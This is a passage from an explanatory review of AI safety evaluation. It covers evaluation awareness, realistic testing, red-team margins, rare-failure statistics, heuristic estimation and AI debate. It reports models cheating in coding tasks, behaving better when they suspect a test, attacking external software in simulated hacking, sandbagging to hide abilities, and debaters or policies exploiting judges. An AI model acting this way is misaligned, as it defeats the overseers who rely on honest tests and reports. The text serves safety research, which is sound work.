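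Newer models may be more sensitive to being told they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post by peralice, reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked in a coding environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the author added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work and a single environment. Still, it measures the change in behaviour directly, which makes it a better kind of evidence than a count of how often a model mentions tests.

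The effect can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. According to OpenAI, the model attacked external software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it correctly believed nothing was real, the test overstates the danger. The institute was running further experiments to check whether this was the case.

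A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts results more when it is concentrated on the tasks where the model would otherwise cheat. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a random half of all tests, testers measure a rate of 5%, and they can recover the true rate by looking only at the runs without suspicion. But the tasks on which it would cheat may also be the ones that look like tests. If it suspects all of those, the measured rate is zero, even among the runs without suspicion.

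### Making tests harder to recognise

One approach is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models, kept each conversation up to its last step, and had Astra produce the next one. A simulator supplied the results of any tools Astra used. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

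Astra voiced awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of these simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Excluding the tasks where either model did so did not change the comparison much, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but the exclusion misses any tasks where a model suspected an evaluation without writing so.

OpenAI also measured how realistic the simulation was. Another AI model compared each simulated run with the real one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) applied the same kind of measure to conversations generated by Petri. At first, these passed as real only 4.6% of the time. Giving Petri genuine system prompts,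 tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%.

The added realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated. Perhaps their behaviour never depended on believing the tests were real, or perhaps tests that fool a judge a third of the time are still too easy to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard way to measure how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a given test is, so testers can at least find and replace the most obvious ones.

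Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity to make it act less as if it were being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which this made a model behave more as it does in ordinary use. But the altered model differs slightly from the one the developer will deploy, so testers have to establish that the intervention did not also change the behaviour they wanted to measure.

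### Testing with a margin

Defenders of adversarial simulation propose compensating for the gap between today's adversaries and a superhuman system by making the test harder than reality in other ways. Experimenters can tell the adversary how the overseers work, give it many attempts and train it directly to fool them. They can also give the overseers less time, fewer tools or a weaker AI assistant than they would have in practice. If the overseers still catch nearly every attempt, a real adversary without these advantages should do worse.

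The rating formula that Engels and colleagues used shows how large such a margin can be. Suppose a test gives the adversary advantages worth 200 points and the overseer handicaps worth another 200, and the overseer still wins 91% of the time. Against the same adversary in real conditions, the overseer would win 99% of the time. The adversary would have to improve by 400 points before the overseer's real chances fell to 91%.

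Taylor and colleagues gave their red team this kind of advantage by letting it train sandbagging directly into the models. The models therefore did not have to plan their deception in writing, where the blue team might have read it. Their paper describes this setup as probably over-conservative for current systems. Because the test favoured the red team, the blue team's defeat is weak evidence that existing models could hide their abilities from auditors, but a victory would have been strong evidence that they could not.

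The margin argument also treats ability as a single quantity, assuming that extra information can make up for missing skill. This is reasonable if a stronger adversary would do the same things more reliably, such as writing more backdoors that work, but less so if it would use a different kind of attack, because no margin measured with a weaker adversary would reveal that attack.

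## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Even a realistic test with a strong adversary can miss a rare failure. A developer may run a model thousands of times before release, and the public may then run it a billion times a day. Before approving the release, someone has to estimate how high the failure rate could be even though no failures occurred in testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gets smaller as *p* grows. It reaches 5% when

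(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests produce no failures, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a self-driving car that covers a million miles without incident, the bound is about three failures per million miles.

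After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, a system with that rate would fail 300,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests cannot distinguish a system that never fails from one that would fail thousands of times a day.

### A billion hours without a failure

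Aviation engineers have faced this problem for decades. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this requirement is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that barely met it would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

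By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing one unit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a stricter standard of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A unit that just met this standard would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

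AI developers can run many more copies than that, so time is less of an obstacle for them. But somebody has to judge each result, and Butler and Finelli point out that judging a result often takes longer than producing it. If testers recognise only a fraction *d* of the failures they see, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). With 10,000 clean tests and testers who notice one failure in ten, the bound is 3 in 1,000. If no tester can recognise a superhuman system's failures, *d* is zero and the tests put no bound on the failure rate.

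Testers who find a failure can fix its cause and continue, but progress slows because the most common faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so, strictly speaking, the count of clean runs should restart from zero after each fix.

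Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone should believe after a test with no failures. A person who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should, after *t* hours without a failure, give even odds that the system will run another *t* hours without one. By the same calculation, 1,000 failure-free hours justify 95% confidence in only about 53 more.

Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record. If all ten of a company's previous projects met their safety goals, a similar calculation still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of failing to do so. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if the new product is a much more capable AI system. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with failure-free tests increases confidence, but not dramatically.

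### When the tests do not resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. That assumption can fail even without an adversary, for example if users find new applications for a model or testers write a thousand variations on the same ten prompts.

A failure rate estimated on random inputs does not apply when an adversary chooses the inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that inputs that are very rare in testing can become much more common when attackers look for them. Suppose one prompt in a trillion makes a model explain how to build a weapon. If people chose prompts at random, a billion uses a day would produce this failure about once every three years. But an attacker who finds such a prompt can cause the failure every time, and can publish the prompt.

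A bound on the average failure rate does not limit the harm the worst input can cause. It also does not help if the model has a secret trigger or behaves better when it detects a test.

### Testing a sample of requirements

Developers can prepare for rare situations by testing them separately instead of waiting for them to occur. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds a theory on this idea. It represents what people want from a system as a large collection of requirements, each with a way to score the system's errors, a range of situations, and the highest acceptable average error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary driving and another might cover emergencies, so that better ordinary driving cannot compensate for too many collisions in emergencies.

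The theory gives a certificate that works like the rule of three, with requirements in place of runs. Testers draw requirements at random from the collection, try the system in a few situations for each, and accept it only if it passes every time. To be 95% confident that the system's error is more than 0.1 above the acceptable level (on a scale from 0 to 1) for at most 1% of requirements, they need 600 requirements with 35 situations each, or 21,000 trials.

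Under the rule of three, 300 requirements would be enough. The theorem requires twice as many because 35 situations guarantee only a 50% chance of exposing a violation. The same correction applies when testers recognize only half the failures they see.

The theorem assumes that the system does not change during testing and that the testers draw requirements independently. If developers use the results to improve the system, they need fresh requirements to certify the new version. The certificate also depends on the collection of requirements, which might contain hundreds of near-copies of one requirement and none for a danger that nobody thought of. The 1% of requirements that the system may violate could also include the most important one.

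Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements and look for missing ones by studying how systems fail. This might improve the collection of requirements, but the theorem does not cover an agent that adapts to the system it is testing. The agent might also have the same blind spots as the system.

Another of their theorems describes how to train several models and choose between them at random so that, on average, they meet every requirement used in training. It assumes that a single model could meet all the requirements with room to spare, and that training reliably finds a nearly optimal model however developers weight the requirements. It is still an open question when success on the training requirements will extend to new ones.

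### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures in deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if somebody repeats it. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look harmless when tried once, but it is much more worrying than a query with a probability of one in a billion.

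The worst query in a large sample is usually worse than the worst in a small one. The method measures how quickly the risk rises within the test as queries get rarer, and assumes that the trend continues. For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the queries become ten times rarer. If this continues, the worst query in 10,000 will elicit the behavior about 1% of the time (10⁻²), and the worst in 100,000 about 10% of the time (10⁻¹).

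Jones and colleagues plot −ln(−ln *p*) against the logarithm of the number of queries, where *p* is the elicitation probability, and fit a straight line to the ten riskiest queries. They justify the fit with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events like record floods.

To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Across a wider range of models and sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

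Small risks can also add up even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the model will give about ten harmful answers.

These results are good enough to be useful, because a developer who expects a failure can fix it before release. But Jones and colleagues did not test extrapolation by a factor of a million, which is what predicting failures across a billion uses from a test of a thousand would require. Their attackers also did not adapt to the model's answers, and the small and large samples came from the same source. The method would not predict failures caused by a secret trigger, because such a trigger produces no near misses.

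### Shorter proofs from a better understanding

Researchers who can inspect a model's internals can also try to work out why it behaves as it does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied whether this understanding makes it easier to prove things about a model. To test this, they trained very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest number in a short list.

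Proving the network's accuracy without understanding how it works requires checking every list. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. But suppose the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. We can then check separately that larger numbers attract more attention, which involves only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and that the copying works.

The shorter proof gives only a lower bound on accuracy, because it has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. A more faithful explanation leaves out less, so the bound is tighter. The main obstacle was small leftover errors with no pattern. Suppose there are 100 of these, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and the total rarely exceeds 0.2, but a proof must allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 1. As these worst-case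 allowances accumulate, the bound can become too weak to be useful.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. Better explanations give higher guarantees with less computation. The method is useful for interpretability research but a long way from certifying a language model. The networks Gross and colleagues studied had a single layer and lacked several standard components.

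### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is trying to make such estimates with heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. A detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Random testing would need around 10¹⁸ runs to find one, but about three million runs would be enough to estimate the three rates.

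The estimate could be badly wrong if the conditions are not independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to exclude this possibility. A heuristic argument can be revised when somebody finds the connection, but until then it gives false reassurance. A deceptive system could contain connections that nobody has found.

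ARC's researchers hope to solve this with better explanations. They conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that a program can use to estimate the network's average behaviour. The estimate would be at least as accurate as one from random testing with the same amount of computation. No human would need to understand the explanation.

Such a program would not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, random testing would suggest that the output is nearly always 1. The program counts only those hundred if nothing known about the network's structure explains the result. This caution is valuable if a model behaves well only on the kinds of input that its testers try.

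### Experiments with rare outputs

Wu and Hilton, who worked at ARC, tested several methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They gave each model random sequences, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often it would predict a particular unlikely word or word fragment next. They used about four billion runs per model and type of sequence to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The methods could use only 65,536 runs, so random testing would usually have found no cases of the model predicting that word or fragment.

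The most accurate method was importance sampling, which tests more of the inputs that make the event likely and then corrects for this oversampling. For example, if an event occurs on one in a billion ordinary inputs but on 1% of the chosen inputs, each occurrence counts as one ten-millionth of an occurrence.

A heuristic method did less well but still beat random testing. It split the model's final internal state in each of 65,536 real runs into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It then combined every first part with every second part to produce more than four billion hypothetical runs.

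*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If a tenth of all inputs pass the first step, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, one input in a billion passes the ninth. Testers can estimate the fraction that passes each step without a billion runs.

Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure, so it doesn't help when finding them is infeasible. Wu and Hilton remain interested in heuristic methods because these might work even then.

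*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, including averages, correlations and measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes this description.

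On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the computation. It was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. That many random tests would almost always have found no events.

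### From random networks to trained ones

These networks were untrained, and the method relies on their weights being random. Training creates structure that the statistical description would not capture. The method also gets worse with depth, and its most detailed version did worse than random testing on networks with eight hidden layers.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the network. If this worked, developers could train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophe that had never occurred in testing. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

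A critic quoted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that explaining anything interesting about a network first requires explaining how it allocates its limited capacity, which is a very hard problem. A reply in the same discussion says that the current plan no longer requires this. The new estimators need explanations only for structured quantities, not random ones. This is consistent with the results on random networks, but it remains unclear whether anyone can find explanations for trained networks.

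Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, returned to lead the group in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He gives the group a roughly 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

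## Debate between AI systems: a theorem, an attack and a repaired theorem

Debate tries to reduce a question that nobody could answer to a small one that a human judge can. It therefore relies on people, unlike the explanations that the Alignment Research Center hopes to find, which would not have to make sense to them. Debate has the longest record of both proofs and attacks of any safety proposal. Its first theorem dates from 2018. By 2020 experimenters had found a way for dishonest debaters to win that the theorem did not cover. A second theorem, published in 2025 to deal with this, had to be corrected.

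### The 2018 theorem

The theorem replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play optimally, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes. One example is which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

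The judge can manage this because a debate follows only one disputed step at a time. Suppose a debater claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The rules require the debater to say how many are below 500. If it gives the true figure, 95, it is committed to 74 in the upper half, which has only 73. If it gives a false figure, its count for the lower half is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds the two disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. A debate about how many primes there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take only about 100 rounds, although the range contains more than 10³⁰ numbers.

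The general proof works in the same way. A standard result in computer science is that every yes-or-no question *q* in PSPACE has the answer "yes" exactly when a statement of this form is true:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The answer is "yes" exactly when the first debater can force a win, meaning that it has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, it has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge *H* accepts. Without an opponent, the judge could settle only questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody supplies them, a class called NP.

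Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs debated what a handwritten digit was, and an image classifier judged the debate from only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

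Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate on harder questions, including physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. *Debate update* (December 2020) reports that dishonest debaters found several ways to win, such as making an ambiguous claim and deciding later what it had meant. The remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to what happened later. With this rule, the theorem extends to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE.

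They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose the question is whether a 617-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes that neither debater can find. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not give its factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

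The problem gets worse as arguments get longer. In a false argument with 1,024 steps, the honest debater gets down to a single step by choosing ten times which half to examine. If exactly one step is wrong and each choice is a guess, the debate reaches the flaw in one of every 1,024 attempts on average. In the others, the judge examines a correct step and sides with the dishonest debater.

The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because a liar can claim that a sound 1,024-step argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, one debater defends it, the other says it contains an error but cannot say where, and any step the judge checks is almost certainly correct. By the rule of three, the judge would need about 3,000 random checks without finding an error to be 95% confident that no step is wrong, so reading all 1,024 steps would be quicker.

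Obfuscation violates the 2018 theorem's assumption of optimal play, so it does not refute the theorem. A debater with unlimited computing power would factor the number and point to the false claim. The theorem does not cover real debaters, whose computing power is limited.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the example with factors would fool a careful judge, since the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater built an argument by repeatedly choosing a plausible subclaim that would probably be true if the answer was right and had about even odds of being true if it was wrong. Two honest arguments had already reached about 30 steps when less than half of each was written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest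 debater.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or if its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. Each of the two later repairs relies on one of these conditions.

### The first repair: write everything down

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which requires the whole argument to be on the page:

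1. The first debater writes out every step of an argument for its answer.
2. The second debater names a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step.

An honest debater can now work through the steps and find the bad one instead of guessing. The guarantee is that it can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if its opponent can use exponentially more.

The remaining assumption is that the debater can write out a complete argument in steps a person can judge. This excludes the most impressive uses of the original game, such as the prime-counting example, where a debater could not list a separate step for each of the 10³⁰ numbers. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), an AI system that writes software would have to supply documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism of the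 code in advance.

### The second repair: ask for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate again follows one branch of a large argument, but the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each claim.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". The more likely the estimator considers the prover's answer, the more the prover earns on average.
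2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the main claim than the estimator gave before, and the prover predicted the direction of the change, the prover gains and the estimator loses. If the prover predicted the wrong direction, it loses.
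5. The prover picks one subclaim, and both return to step 2. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can answer that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim is therefore 90% likely to be true. These answers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check.

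If the prover then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it does no better by saying that 90% is too high. The estimator can therefore keep the prover from gaining on average without finding the flaw.

### What the repaired theorem guarantees

The estimator could also use this tactic against a true claim. Even if all ten subclaims are true, it can say that one of them is false. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim. If it repeats the tactic one level down, it is only one point off on each subclaim there. An honest prover would earn very little for exposing such small errors.

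The theorem therefore requires stability. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims lead to only a small doubt about the main claim. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a chain of 30 steps that must all be right, ρ is 30.

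The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round to make up for the shrinking errors. For an argument with *d* levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- **An honest prover can win.** If the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim and its breakdown is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is.
- **A dishonest prover gains little.** For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not exponentially more as the question gets longer.

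To maximise its reward, a prover should therefore tell the truth. Only the first guarantee requires stability, so an honest prover can lose the debate if its argument is unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest prover.

How much the protocol improves on random checking depends on ρ. With three levels, training would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates for a useful signal on arguments like the one about drug studies. For 30-step chains, it would need on the order of 30³ = 27,000, which is no better than picking subclaims at random. Mathematical proofs have this chain structure, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate only for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence.

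The theorem's original proof had an error. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), and the main theorem did not follow under that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. They are co-authors of the corrected version, dated July 2026.

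### What the repaired theorem leaves open

Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many people's views on obfuscation. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the first version, Barnes said the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. People already knew that a judge could stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting sound arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and the new protocol accepts them only if they are stable.

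It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. According to the summary, a prover can construct one by taking a majority vote among enough independent pieces of evidence. But ten studies that share a faulty data set are not independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who does not work on debate, examines this problem and notes that asking the judge questions cannot verify independence, as the original paper acknowledges.

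The theorem also shows only that a good enough estimator exists, not that ordinary training would find one. The proof builds such an estimator step by step, but each step requires the correct answers, which nobody has when the questions are too hard for people. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*k*), where *k* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only if the prover uses a few per round.

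Another result applies when training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do much better by changing its strategy. With ρ = 4 and three levels, for example, it limits the prover's error rate to 5% only if the prover's knowledge and the stability condition each fail on at most one question in 25,600.

The two sides must also know roughly the same things. Irving says in the discussion that if the prover is a different or stronger model, it could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. Using two copies of one model avoids a gap in ability, but then the estimator cannot be relied on to expose something both copies would prefer to hide.

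### Do debates help judges?

The theorems assume a judge who answers the final question correctly, so experimenters have tried to measure how accurate real judges are. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the experiments of 2023 and 2024, in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

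Two of these experiments showed when debate helps. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read, and found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried tasks, including mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of the benefit in the first experiment probably came from debaters passing on evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

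**Human judges.** *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the basic version, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

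Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of judges voted and confident members' votes counted for more. Letting judges discuss the debate did not help. The gain from voting is a real improvement on difficult questions, but random guessing would be right half the time. A developer who trained a model on such verdicts would reward the wrong answer in at least a third of debates.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

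**When a critic helps.** *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

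In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate, although five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing to a single critique. This fits poorly with the theory, which gets its power from following a dispute through many rounds, but these tasks may have been simple enough for one objection to settle.

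**Training with debate.** Judging is harder when a model is trained to win the judge's approval, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training, so they could tell when the judge was wrong.

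Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic trained to find fault, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that figure and the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

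The result depended on a word limit for the critic. In early trials without one, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

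In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters using prover-estimator debate, the repaired protocol, on questions about long texts. The training failed. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. In a sample debate with a slightly larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

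Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn. Their models may have been too weak, since models that cannot break a question into relevant parts cannot play the game. The experiment confirms that a proof about equilibrium does not guarantee that training will reach one. It did not test obfuscation, because the models never learned to argue well enough.

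There is still little evidence about how often AI debaters would use obfuscated arguments. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original proposal had been too small or too shallow to detect the problem. Barnes would like well-trained judges to spend more time on each debate, and would evaluate a protocol by whether it finds the correct answer very reliably rather than whether it beats a baseline.

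### The safety case, claim by claim

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case sketch shortly before the first version of the prover-estimator theorem came out, and left a place in the sketch for the theorem. The table breaks the sketch's four main claims about an AI research agent into smaller ones. The last column gives the kind of support that Buhl and colleagues offer or hope to obtain for each.

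| Claim | Support | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Training has taught the debaters to play well** | | |
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play well | The prover-estimator theorem | Proof |
| Training has settled down | Rewards have levelled off and answers look reasonable | Experiment |
| Training can find the best strategies in a reasonable time | A theorem about much simpler games | Neither |
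| Debaters holding back is the main way this could fail | A hunch, with the evidence box left blank | Neither |
| The debaters are not holding back | Early ideas for tests | Neither |
| **2. Playing well means answering correctly** | | |
| A debate gives almost the same answer as examining every possible argument | The prover-estimator theorem | Proof |
| Examining every possible argument would lead to the truth | Informal theory | Neither |
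| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates | Experiment |
| A model trained to imitate the judges does so faithfully | Tests of whether it could deceive | Experiment |
| Small errors do not change the answer | Evidence box left blank | Neither |
| **3. The error rate stays low in use** | Continued training, with checks that it is set up properly | Neither |
| **4. A few errors cannot cause a disaster** | | |
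| Sabotage would take many bad actions | Experts' analysis of possible attacks | Neither |
| The agent will not take that many | A calculation from its error rate | Proof, given the other claims |

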